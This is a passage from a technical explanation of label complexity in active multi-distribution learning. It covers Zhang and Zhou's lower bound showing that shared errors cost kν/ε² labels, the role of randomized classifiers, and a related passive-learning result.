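| Active, Zhang and Zhou | θ(d + k)ν²/ε² + kν/ε² | 262,000 |

Rittler and Chaudhuri's algorithm improved on the passive bound known in 2023 but not on the tightened one. In the last row, 250,000 of the 262,000 labels go to estimating the shared errors. This term limits the reduction from the tightened passive bound to the active one to a factor of at most 1 + d/k, which is 6 here. With a single distribution, the possible reduction is a factor of about 1/ν, or 250. Active learning therefore helps most when H is rich and there are few distributions.

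The algorithm takes ν as an input, and if the value is too low, the first step may eliminate h*. The constants also limit the algorithm's use, because when ν is 0.005 or more, 200ν is at least 1 and the first step eliminates nothing.

### Why the shared errors cost kν/ε² labels

Zhang and Zhou prove that the term kν/ε² is unavoidable for some problems if the learner must return a classifier from H. The result holds for k ≥ 2 and ν between 8ε and 1/2. The proof needs only two classifiers in H, which disagree on two examples and agree on k others.

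When ν = 0.04 and ε = 0.005, every distribution in the proof except D₁ has a shared error of either 0.01 or 0.03.

| | On D₁ | Where the shared error is 0.01 | Where the shared error is 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 0 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| h₂ | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

If the shared error is 0.01 on every distribution from D₂ to D_k, the worst-case error is 0.03 for h₁ and 0.04 for h₂, so the learner must return h₁. If the shared error is 0.03 on even one of them, the worst-case error of h₁ rises to 0.05, and the learner must return h₂. The learner therefore has to check all k − 1 distributions, even if it knows every label in the region of disagreement. Each check amounts to telling apart two coins that land heads with probabilities of about ν/2 − 2ε and ν/2 + 2ε, which takes on the order of ν/ε² tosses.

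For a single distribution, the corresponding lower bound for a class this simple is only of order ν²/ε², because the learner can compare the classifiers inside a region of probability of order ν. In this proof, however, the shared mistakes are spread over almost the whole distribution, so the learner has to estimate their rate to a precision of order ε. With the numbers above, ν²/ε² is 64 and ν/ε² is 1,600.

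Zhang and Zhou call the change between the two noise levels a phase transition. When ν is at most ε/100, the number of labels grows only with log(1/ε). When ν is 8ε, kν/ε² equals 8k/ε.

### Randomized classifiers and the limits of the lower bound

The restriction to a single classifier from H matters. Suppose the learner tosses a fair coin for each new example and uses h₁ on heads and h₂ on tails. Its average error is 0.02 on D₁, 0.02 where the shared error is 0.01, and 0.04 where it is 0.03. Its error is never higher than that of the best single classifier, and it needs no labels. It is unknown whether randomized classifiers can avoid the need for extra labels in general. Zhang and Zhou conjecture that similar lower bounds hold for learners that can return classifiers outside H.

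Zhang and Zhou say their algorithms return a classifier from H, but their high-noise algorithm uses a passive learner whose output picks at random among the classifiers it has trained. The lower bound does not strictly apply to such an output. Requiring a fixed classifier from H could also raise the upper bound, since Zhang and colleagues prove that a passive learner with this restriction needs at least on the order of dk/ε² labels for some problems. *Derandomizing Multi-Distribution Learning* (2024) describes randomized classifiers as somewhat problematic when every distribution matters, because their guarantees can differ greatly from those of a fixed classifier.

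A result on passive learning shows that estimating errors can be expensive even without the restriction to H. In *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning* (Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet, 2026), the learner may return a different classifier for each distribution, from H or not. The Bayes classifier belongs to H and is the same for all distributions, and 25% of the labels are wrong at random. For one distribution, about d/ε labels are enough. For k distributions, the learner needs at least on the order of

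d/ε + k·min(1/ε², d/ε).

For d = 50, k = 10 and ε = 0.01, the first term is 5,000 and the second is 50,000, which is the number of labels needed to learn each distribution separately.

Hanashiro and colleagues trace the difficulty to the difference between two kinds of uniform convergence. With d/ε labels, the learner can accurately estimate how much each classifier's error exceeds that of the Bayes classifier, but it cannot accurately estimate the error itself, which is fully affected by the noise. It needs accurate error estimates to check whether a classifier trained on the mixture is good enough for a particular distribution, unless it learns that distribution separately. The learner in this result cannot choose which examples to have labelled, so Zhang and Zhou's conjecture about active learning remains open.
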